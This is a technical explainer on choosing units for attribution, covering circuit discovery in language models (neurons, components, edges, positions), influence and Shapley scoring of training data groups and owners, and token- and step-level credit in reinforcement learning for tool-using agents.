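For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits C. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that S covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 24 units and 21 of them are in S, its reuse is 87.5%.

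To test whether S matters, they replaced its activity with zeros and measured the drop in accuracy. They then subtracted the drop caused by ablating a random control set of units outside S, with the same number of each type as S.

They also tested each task with the other tasks' circuits ablated. If Δ with subscripts A and B is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, the *specificity gap* of task A is

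$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_{A,B}$$

A gap of zero means ablating task A's own circuit harms task A no more than ablating another task's circuit does. The table shows results for EAP-IG and for RelP, which takes its slope from a simplified copy of the model. The necessity column shows how much more damage the ablation does than the random control, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

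| Unit and scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | Gap when averages replace zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The two reuse figures are compatible because a block's score is roughly the sum of its neurons' scores. Suppose neuron p scores 8 and neuron q scores 0 on one example, and the scores swap on the next. Their block scores 8 on both examples, so it recurs perfectly, but neither neuron recurs. A researcher who wants to know which parts of the model contribute most to a task may prefer to score blocks, but the block's score doesn't show the change from p to q.

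A component circuit can still contain components that are specific to its task. Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's, and the effect was usually no more task-specific than ablating the whole circuit. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

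### Names that change with every example

The Mary and John task doesn't fit the pattern for neurons. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the circuit was neither needed nor specific, possibly because the neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which perform much of the computation for this task in GPT-2 small.

An experiment with learned features suggests another reason. Li and Subramani repeated their study on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, which includes the output of attention heads. On the Mary and John task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and ablating them left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the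 sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. Each example's own set was at least four times as large as the recurring set, so some of the larger drop may come from removing more features.

On the other tasks, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse across all six tasks was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. Component reuse was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

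Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 units against 2,242. However, much of this difference could come from the selection rule. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons, but the top 10% of only those features that differed between the original and altered prompts. For each example, the neuron circuit therefore started with about 24,000 units and the feature circuit with only 1,100 to 3,100.

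### How much of a model is 10%?

A similar problem affects the main comparison, because 10% of a model's components is a different share of the model from 10% of its neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% of these components includes 20 to 24 MLP blocks on average, depending on the task, out of 24 components in total. Ablating such a circuit disables most of the MLP blocks, which would probably harm any task. The circuits also have to overlap, since any two sets of 20 blocks out of 26 share at least 14.

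The neuron circuits are far smaller because so few neurons recur. They average 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the model's 239,616. A single MLP block contains 9,216, about four times as many as the average neuron circuit. Some of the difference in specificity could therefore come from how much the researchers removed.

The size of the component circuits also undermines the random control. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, leaving only two for a control. No control of the same size and type is possible, so the evidence that the circuit is needed is weaker than it looks. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares the circuits of different tasks.

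Results for other circuit sizes suggest that size explains part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. At 30%, the neuron circuit for the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B contained about 37,000 neurons, about the number in four whole MLP blocks. Component circuits containing 5% to 30% of components mostly had gaps near zero, but at 1%, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. A cleaner test would compare ablating one MLP block with ablating an equal number of high-scoring neurons from across the model.

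Changing the scoring method also changed the list of components, and by more than changing the task did. The *Jaccard index* of two circuits is the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Removing the RelP component circuits did little more damage than removing random controls. Their small specificity gap is therefore unsurprising, because a circuit that is barely needed for its own task can't be very specific to it.

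The scoring method can matter even more for fine units. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, tests the Mary and John task in Llama-3.2-1B. Keeping 70% of the neurons, selected with EAP-IG, preserved about a quarter of the model's preference for the correct name, compared with about a third when the units were components. Selecting the same number of neurons with EAP, which uses a single slope, produced a circuit that favoured the wrong name.

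The contrast between components and neurons is nevertheless fairly robust, since it appears with both of Li and Subramani's scoring methods and both kinds of ablation. The lists of parts are much less robust. Editing a whole MLP block to change one behaviour is likely to cause side effects on other tasks, whichever method picked the block.

### Testing connections instead of parts

A circuit may include the connections between its parts, called *edges*, as well as the parts themselves, called *nodes*. Edges matter because two circuits can have nearly the same nodes even though only one of them works. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit for the Mary and John task that contained at least 90% of the nodes researchers had identified by hand reproduced 0% of the model's performance.

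Automatic searches for edges usually treat whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Gemma 2 2B has at most about 27,000 pairs of components, but about 29 billion pairs of neurons.

A small invented network shows the difference between testing nodes and testing edges. Node A sends one signal to B and another directly to C, and B sends a signal to C. On the normal prompt, C receives 4 from A and 2 from B. On an altered prompt, it receives 0 from each. C gives the correct answer if its total is at least 3. A researcher proposes a circuit with two edges, A→B and B→C, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from the altered prompt.

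| Test | What the researcher replaces | Total at C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node ablation | nothing, because A, B and C are all in the circuit | 4 + 2 = 6 | correct |
| Edge ablation | the signal on A→C | 0 + 2 = 2 | wrong |

The circuit passes the node test only because of an edge that the researcher left out.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the choice of unit affected the best-known circuit in a language model. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. In their test, the circuit preserved 87% of the model's margin between the two names.

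When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions instead, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. Edge ablation removes everything node ablation does, plus the unlisted edges between the circuit's own parts. The higher score therefore suggests that those extra edges mostly worked against the correct name, whereas A→C helped in the invented network. Ignoring token positions lowered the score.

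Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them. The correct circuit also depends on what replaces the missing signals, even when the model's program is fully known. They studied a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its signal with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing it with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

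### Positions as units

Many automatic methods give an edge one score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this can mislead. The table illustrates them with invented scores.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 |
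| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Edge P has the largest effect at any single position but ranks last because its effects cancel out. Edge Q ranks first although its effect is small everywhere.

On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked edges with and without letting opposite effects cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members. When they used the same ranking method on different sets of prompts, the lists differed in only 3.9%, so sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement. In a similar test for edges like Q, the lists differed by 17.5% between ranking methods and 3.6% between sets of prompts.

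A later method scores each edge separately at each position. For prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", it found circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older method needed for similar performance. The difference partly follows from the choice of unit, because a circuit that ignores positions has to keep each of its edges at every token.

Scoring by position is harder when prompts differ in length, since the fifth token may be a noun in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, although the second has more tokens. The method still adds up an edge's scores within each span, so opposing effects can cancel there too.

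### When different circuits are one mechanism

Researchers who find different circuits under different conditions often infer that the model works differently in each. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference with a copying task. The model received a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and had to produce D. The words came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions.

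The search program ACDC tries removing each edge and discards it if the model's output changes very little. Three runs per condition on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so the models might seem to handle common and rare words differently.

To test whether the differences mattered, they started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges unique to one band and measured how much accuracy improved on every band. On average, the other conditions gained 81% to 97% as much as the band the edges came from, depending on the model. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuits.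 Therefore, the edges that looked specialised for rare or common words were useful for both.

Makou and colleagues argue that *source-level evaluation*, a common way of testing circuits, hides how little a set of edges can do by itself. It preserves every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, while *edge-level evaluation* preserves only the edges in the circuit. In the invented network, A→B is in the circuit, so source-level evaluation also preserves A→C. The total at C is then 6 and the circuit passes. With edge-level evaluation, the total is 2 and the circuit fails.

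In the Pythia models, the core's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level but 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The largest difference, 0.85, was in the largest model. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would conclude that the core did almost the whole task in that model, although its edges alone kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for a claim about which parts are enough when they keep all their outgoing edges, but not for a claim about particular edges.

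Redundancy can explain why a search finds different circuits for one mechanism. Suppose that C in the invented network needs a total input of only 1. The direct edge A→C is then enough, and so is the route through B. A search that removes A→C first has to keep A→B and B→C, while a search that removes B→C first has to keep A→C. The two circuits share no edges, even though the network is the same and uses both routes on every normal prompt. Small differences between sets of prompts can affect which route a search keeps.

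Results from repeated searches on the same band fit this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the negative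 result for word frequency more convincing, though a network trained to have two separate routes is an easier case than an ordinary language model.

Two bands could still use the same edge at different positions. The transfer test would miss this difference because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together. Makou and colleagues compared how edges' scores were distributed across positions and found a very small but statistically reliable difference between bands.

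The low reuse of neurons in Li and Subramani's study may have a similar explanation. If several neurons can do the same job, the scores may select different ones for different examples even though the model computes the answer in the same way. An experimenter could test this by ablating the neurons selected for one example while the model runs on another example of the same task. If the damage is about as large as on the original example, the two circuits probably belong to one mechanism.

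Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, because circuits with the same parts may work differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes circuits as sets of nodes, edges, or edges together with the channels that carry information along them. Makou and colleagues cite its finding that the same name-mover head can carry different signals for different sentence templates. An analyst who compared only nodes would count that head as shared and miss the difference.

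## Attributing to training data: examples, groups and owners

Researchers can switch off a head in a finished model, but they can't delete a training example from it, because training spreads each example's effect over all the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Removing training data therefore means training another model without it. Let θ̂ be the parameters learned from the full training set D, and let f be an outcome such as the model's loss on a test question. The exact effect of removing a set of examples S is

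$$\mathcal{I}(S) = f(\hat\theta_{D\setminus S}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the loss rises without S, so S was helping.

Suppose two news sites published nearly identical articles giving the year a bridge opened, and nothing else in the training data mentions it. The losses in this example are invented.

| Articles in the training data | Loss on a question about the year |
|---|---|
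| neither | 2.00 |
| either one | 0.50 |
| both | 0.45 |

Removing one article raises the loss by only 0.05, so exact leave-one-out gives each article almost no credit, even though removing both raises the loss by 1.55. If an engineer instead starts with neither article, adding either one alone lowers the loss by 1.50. Summing the two gains overestimates their combined effect because it counts the shared effect twice, predicting a fall of 3.00, which is more than the entire loss.

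### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate these effects from a single trained model, without any retraining:

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i\in S} \nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

N is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the model's loss on training example z. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, describes how fast the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse of H and by the example's weight, 1/N, estimates how much each parameter would change if the example were removed. Multiplying each of these changes by the matching entry in the gradient of f and adding the results gives the estimated change in the outcome.

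The formula makes two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to losing data and one for how the outcome responds to the parameters, so a group's estimate is always the sum of its members' estimates. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

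A tiny model shows the double counting. It always predicts the average of its training numbers, which are four zeros. The test number is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss starts at 0.5. Adding data instead of removing it reverses the sign of the formula, which then predicts that adding one training example with the value 1 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adding two lowers it by 0.5, to zero. In fact, adding one moves the average to 1/5 and adding two moves it to 1/3, so the loss falls by 0.18 and 0.28 respectively.

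In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that, on several real datasets, the predicted effects of removing many kinds of groups correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predicted sizes were far off. An analyst could therefore often rely on the predicted ranking of groups but not on the predicted sizes. Koh and colleagues also proved that this correlation need not hold in general, and their experiments mostly used linear classifiers.

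### A term for pairs

Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move, but add the curvature of the outcome. Write u for the inverse of H multiplied by an example's gradient, and H with the subscript f for the Hessian of the outcome. Their estimate for removing S is

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(S) + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\kappa(i,j), \qquad \kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j$$

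If the outcome's loss curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive for two examples that shift the parameters in similar ways and negative for two that shift them in opposite ways. The sum pairs each example with itself, so it also corrects the scores of single examples.

The term has the same sign for adding data as for removing it. Adding helpful near-duplicates therefore brings less benefit than the simple sum predicts, and removing them does more harm. In the model that predicts an average, the corrected estimate for adding two examples is a fall of 0.375, which is closer to the true fall of 0.28 than the simple sum's 0.5. The remaining error arises because the method still assumes that the average moves to 1/2, when it actually moves to 1/3.

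This limitation matters most when examples are completely redundant. If either bridge article is enough to teach the year, a model trained on both has almost no loss on either, so their gradients are close to zero. Both terms of the estimate are then tiny, even though removing both articles would ruin the answer.

Heo and colleagues found that, for a simple two-class classifier, the sign of κ depends on how similar two examples are and whether they share a label. Two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels. In the second case, the two together show where the boundary between the classes lies.

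They compared the estimates with real retraining on six pairs of datasets and models:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | logistic regression; a small neural network |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | a small neural network |
| Strength of concrete | a small neural network |
| Progression of Parkinson's disease | a small neural network |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-9, an image network |

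Each group contained a randomly chosen example and the training examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Groups had 400 members, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. For each of 50 groups per pair, the researchers retrained the model without the group and measured the change in average test loss.

The rank correlation between the simple sum and these real changes ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder pairs. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation on all six pairs, by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups of similar examples, for which simple sums were known to fail, so the improvement may be smaller for other groups.

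The pairwise term also helped to choose training data. For each of seven tasks, the researchers selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the best individual influence scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Choosing one example at a time, with a penalty for overlap with those already chosen, gave 66.9. The two influence methods used the same gradients and differed only in the pairwise term, so the result is strong evidence that individually valuable examples can form a poor group. On the maths problems of GSM8K, however, choosing examples whose text resembled the target task worked better than using the penalty, with 58.4 against 52.7.

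### Groups whose members disagree

Opposite effects can cancel out in a group of training examples, as they can in a paragraph. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) shows that the usual group estimate is equivalent to replacing all the members with a single point at the centre of their individual effects. This estimate leaves out the spread around the centre, so the paper measures it separately, as half the variance of the members' influence scores. In all three models tested, estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with more spread.

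To improve the estimates, they divided each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients. Adding the clusters' estimates would return the original sum, so they scaled each estimate by its own multiplier, which they chose using the curvature of the removed examples' loss. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when predictions have the wrong size. Using two multipliers instead of one for the whole group raised R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for a classifier of dogs and fish, from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9, and from 0.993 to 0.995 for a network trained on MNIST.

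These figures measure agreement with an adjusted version of the already trained model, not with a retrained one. The researchers adjusted the model to reduce the group's weight, penalizing large changes to its outputs and parameters. Against this reference, even the simple sum ranked groups accurately, whereas Heo and colleagues found rank correlations near zero on some tasks. The two studies also formed groups differently. Choi and colleagues drew members at random, so few would have been near-duplicates. A method that works for random groups may therefore fail for the groups an analyst cares about, such as copies of one article.

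### Scoring groups from the start

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that single examples may be the wrong unit for large datasets. Removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by more than the random variation between training runs, so its exact score may have little meaning. They divide the data into k groups and score each group directly. Leave-one-out then requires training only k + 1 models. For influence functions, processing a group's gradients together contributed to speedups of 10 to 50 times in their tests. The group's influence is still the sum of its members' influences, so it does not account for interactions among them.

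How they formed the groups mattered as well as the size. In the most important random groups of 64 examples, about half the examples had positive individual scores and half had negative ones. When they grouped examples with similar gradients, the most important group contained only examples with positive scores. Users who keep or discard whole groups have good reason to prefer grouping by gradient similarity, because keeping a mixed group means keeping harmful examples along with helpful ones.

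The best group size depended on the task. One test removed the 75% of CIFAR-10 examples that scored lowest under TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.4% when examples were scored individually and 87.5% when they were scored in groups of 1,024. But large groups can hide isolated errors. In a search for mislabelled examples in a language task, one influence method scored 0.667 with single examples, 0.695 with small groups and 0.508 with groups of 256. Checking examples at random would score about 0.5.

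### Splitting a dataset among subsidiaries

When AI developers pay for training data, the natural unit is an owner, and owners can change how their data is divided into units. Lee and colleagues describe a *shell company attack*, in which an owner splits a dataset among several subsidiaries to collect a larger total payment. The attack works against the group-as-one Shapley score, which treats each owner as a single player.

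Suppose owners A and B each hold two equally useful blocks of data. A model's performance is 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 when it trains on zero, one, two, three and four blocks. A and B each get credit for 7.5 of the 15. B then sets up two companies with one block each. A's data now raise performance by 12 if they are added first, 14 − 8 = 6 if second and 15 − 12 = 3 if last, for an average of 7.

| Who splits | A's total | B's total |
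|---|---|---|
| nobody | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| only B | 7 | 8 |
| both | 7.5 | 7.5 |

B gains 0.5 at A's expense, although the data and the final model are the same. A can recover the loss by splitting too, so the payment rule encourages both owners to create companies that serve no other purpose.

Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total when all the data come independently from the same source and the gains from extra data shrink by less and less. Let g(s) be the average gain in performance from adding one more example to a training set of s examples. The condition is

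$$g(s) - g(s+1) > g(s+1) - g(s+2)$$

This is a condition on the third differences of performance, like the earlier condition that determined whether merging units was beneficial. In the example, successive blocks add 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the gains fall by 4, then 2, then 1. The condition holds because each fall is smaller than the one before. Many learning curves flatten in this way.

This condition doesn't always hold. If the blocks added 7, 6, 4 and 1, the falls from one block to the next would grow, and splitting would lower B's total from 9 to about 8.7. A learning curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off violates the condition around the point where its growth begins to slow. An owner's best strategy therefore depends on how much data the developer already has.

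Lee and colleagues also tested the attack on Stable Diffusion, an image generator they had fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They split Google's images into sets of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. For images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", the group-as-one score then gave Google and Sprite larger shares than Vodafone.

### Two theorems about fairness

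Their solution is the sum-of-members score, which adds up the Shapley values of an owner's individual examples. In the example with blocks, each block is worth 3.75 and each owner gets 7.5, whichever companies hold the blocks. They prove that this is the only group score that satisfies five axioms:

- **Null player:** a group gets zero if none of its subsets ever changes performance.
- **Symmetry:** two groups get equal scores if their members match one to one and matching members are interchangeable.
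- **Linearity:** if the performance measure is a weighted sum of two measures, so is the score.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data.
- **Faithfulness:** a group's score doesn't depend on how other owners divide their data.

The proof starts with the partition in which every example is its own group. There, the first four axioms are Shapley's original ones, so each example must get its Shapley value. Suppose the examples in S are then merged and all others stay separate. By faithfulness, the others keep their scores, so by efficiency S gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. By faithfulness again, S has the same score in every other partition that contains it.

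A different theorem supports the group-as-one score. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proves that this score is the only one to satisfy linearity, symmetry, efficiency and a rule for groups that add nothing, when all four apply to whole groups. Jullum and colleagues similarly object that the sum-of-members score is not, in general, a proper Shapley value for a game whose players are the groups. Mathematics alone can't settle the dispute, because the theorems define the players differently.

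The group-as-one score is the average amount an owner adds when each owner contributes either everything or nothing. It suits a negotiation in which publishers license their whole archives. The sum-of-members score is the average amount an owner's examples add when any example can be present without the others, whoever owns it. It suits a payment scheme in which companies can easily split or merge. In the insurance model that Jullum and colleagues explained, a feature group such as "details of the car" has no owner who could split it to increase its score, so the case against treating it as one player is much weaker.

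To predict what would happen if B withdrew its data, a developer needs the leave-one-out effect of the whole owner, which neither score measures. In the example with blocks, performance would fall from 15 to 12, a loss of 3, although B's scores range from 7 to 8.

Faithfulness is also useful when nobody is trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes from the records of 442 patients. They grouped the patients in seven ways using sex, age and body mass index, and added up the group scores within each age band. The young patients always ranked first under the sum-of-members score, whereas the young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked first in at least one grouping under the group-as-one score. The sum-of-members ranking is stable by definition, apart from estimation error, so its stability isn't independent evidence that the young patients'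 data were the most valuable. But the experiment shows that an arbitrary choice of grouping can reverse a conclusion about real data.

A practical drawback of the sum-of-members score is that Shapley values depend partly on models trained on very few examples. A language model trained on ten documents has no meaningful performance. Lee and colleagues suggest adding uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels, until a training set reaches a minimum size, which the analyst has to choose.

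### Copied data and the smallest unit

The faithfulness theorem doesn't apply when owners copy each other's data, because copying changes the data as well as the grouping. Suppose A holds the only example that teaches a fact worth 12, and B holds nothing useful. If B submits a copy, each example has a Shapley value of 6, so B takes half of A's payment. If B submits two copies, each of the three examples is worth 4 and B collects 8. The group-as-one score limits B to 6 however many copies it submits, unless it also divides them among subsidiaries.

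Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring, but regard protection against both attacks as an open problem. They note that Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores can discourage honest owners from duplicating their own data when each addition helps less as the dataset grows. Those scores don't deter an owner who only copies from others. Removing duplicates also requires rules for how similar two articles must be to count as one and which owner gets the credit.

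The theorem also assumes a fixed division of the data into examples. Suppose A submits its two blocks as one long document, B submits its blocks as two short ones, and the developer treats each document as an example. The sum-of-members scores are then 7 for A and 8 for B, the same as when B alone created subsidiaries, so B can carry out the same attack by splitting its text into more documents. A developer can prevent this by dividing everyone's text into pieces of a fixed length before scoring, but a different length could change the payments, so the contract needs to specify the length.

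## Giving credit in reinforcement learning: tokens, steps and turns

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a language model that uses tools over many turns) may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. Training makes each token more or less likely according to its credit, or share of that reward, so each token needs a credit value even if the researcher divides the agent's work into steps.

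### Credit as a comparison with the average

Credit usually means the *advantage* of an action. Let the state s be everything that has happened in the attempt so far, and let the *policy* be the model's probabilities for what to do next. V(s) is the average final reward when the model continues from s. Q(s, a) is the average when it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The advantage is the difference:

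$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This is removal by resampling, which Bogdan and colleagues applied to sentences in a reasoning trace. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the expected reward.

Because the advantage compares an action with what the model usually does, a necessary action can get no credit. If a model always closes its commands with a bracket, resampling produces the same bracket every time, so the bracket's advantage is zero. Leave-one-out would give it the full reward, because the command would fail without it.

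### Why token credits add up to a step's credit

Suppose that the only reward comes at the end, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones (no *discounting*), and that each action leads to exactly one next state. Then Q for an action is simply V of the state it leads to, so the advantage of token t is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Adding up the advantages of the tokens from i to j − 1 cancels every value in between:

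$$\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\left[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right] = V(s_j)-V(s_i)$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the whole step, so merging tokens into steps, or steps into longer units, does not change any total.

In an invented example, an agent has to find out when a bridge opened. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so V is the chance of success.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
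|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the bridge | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2. Opens the council's page, which gives the year | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3. Opens a newspaper's page, which gives the same year | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4. Writes the correct answer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The advantages add up to 0.60, the difference between 1 (success) and the initial 0.40 chance of success. If step 2 consists of the tokens "open", "result" and "2", and the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after the first token, stays at 0.60 after the second and rises to 0.90 after the third, the tokens get 0.10, 0 and 0.30. These add up to 0.40, the increase over the whole step.

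Chance events complicate this. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) gives the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Their choices were equally good, so the difference in reward is luck. Similarly, if a search engine returns different results each time, the agent's chance of success can rise or fall for reasons it didn't control. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that in such cases the change in value equals the advantage only on average. Merging tokens within a turn is still harmless, because the environment, which is the source of the luck, responds only after the turn's last token.

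### The first of two redundant steps takes the credit

Steps 2 and 3 are redundant with each other, and the council's page gets all the credit only because the agent opened it first. If the agent had opened them in the opposite order, the newspaper's page would get 0.40 and the council's page nothing. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and would give each page 0.20. Treated as a single unit, the two pages get 0.40 in either order.

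When two steps work only together, the credit each gets depends on how likely the model is to take the second. Suppose an agent must open two particular pages to succeed, and it opens the first half the time. If it then opens the second with probability 0.9, its chance of success rises from 0.45 to 0.90 after the first page and to 1 after the second, so the first page gets most of the credit. If that probability is 0.1, the chance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and then to 1, so the second page gets almost all of the credit. The two steps can therefore swap ranks as training changes the policy.

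*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces sets of actions with fresh draws from a policy, measures the drop in reward for each set, and combines the results with the Shapley formula. In one test environment, the first action selects a branch. On the "skill" branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss does. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both branches, so the first action's advantage is zero whichever branch it selects. A correct last action on the skill branch therefore gets all the credit, 0.5. If these are the only two actions, the Shapley formula gives 0.125 to the first and 0.375 to the last. The first action gets some credit because the correct last action would not have mattered on the luck branch.

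This method suits language models less well because it also resamples any later action whose state has changed, and in a text the state includes every earlier token. Changing one token therefore makes the method resample everything after it, so it can rarely test a later step without an earlier one. Li and colleagues ran their experiments in small environments with few possible states.

### Noise at fine units

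Researchers have to estimate V, either by sampling continuations or by training a *critic*, a model that predicts the final reward from the state. Suppose the chance of success is about one half and each value is estimated from 16 continuations. The difference between two values then has a standard error of about 0.18, so a step with an advantage of 0.40 would probably be distinguishable from noise. If the step has 100 tokens, their average advantage is 0.004, and reducing the standard error to that size would take about 31,000 continuations at every token.

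Adding up the estimated token credits in a step cancels the errors at the points in between, so the total is no noisier than if the researcher had measured only the step's two ends. Those errors still misplace credit within the step, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are right. In the method of Ma, Sun and colleagues, the credits add up exactly however inaccurate the critic is. For 84% of actions, the credit had the same sign as an independent estimate from 16 continuations.

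Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured noise that remains even when the random seeds are fixed. At tokens where a model had almost preferred another choice, Matteson compared the share of correct answers after the original token with the share after the runner-up, usually with four or eight continuations of each. Running the same batch of requests twice with the same seeds changed whether the estimated difference was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of cases. The hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on which requests it processes together, and the resulting rounding differences can change a later token.

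Most published methods return to an earlier point by giving the model the text again instead of restoring its saved internal state. Repeating the text raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. The extra errors roughly cancelled out, so averages over many tokens were largely reliable, but lists of "critical" tokens were not. When Matteson selected tokens whose estimated effect was at least 0.5, the lists from restored states and from repeated text had a Jaccard index between 0.34 and 0.90, depending on the model and settings. The lists from two runs that both used restored states had an index between 0.63 and 0.96. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic removed all the disagreement.

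### Length becomes a weight

Token advantages divide a step's credit among its tokens. Many training methods instead copy a turn's credit to every token in it. If they then average over all tokens in a batch, longer turns count for more. Two turns with equal credit and lengths of 10 and 90 tokens contribute 10% and 90% of the training objective, the number that training tries to increase. Averaging within each turn first, then across turns, gives each 50%. The resulting changes to the model's parameters may have different proportions.

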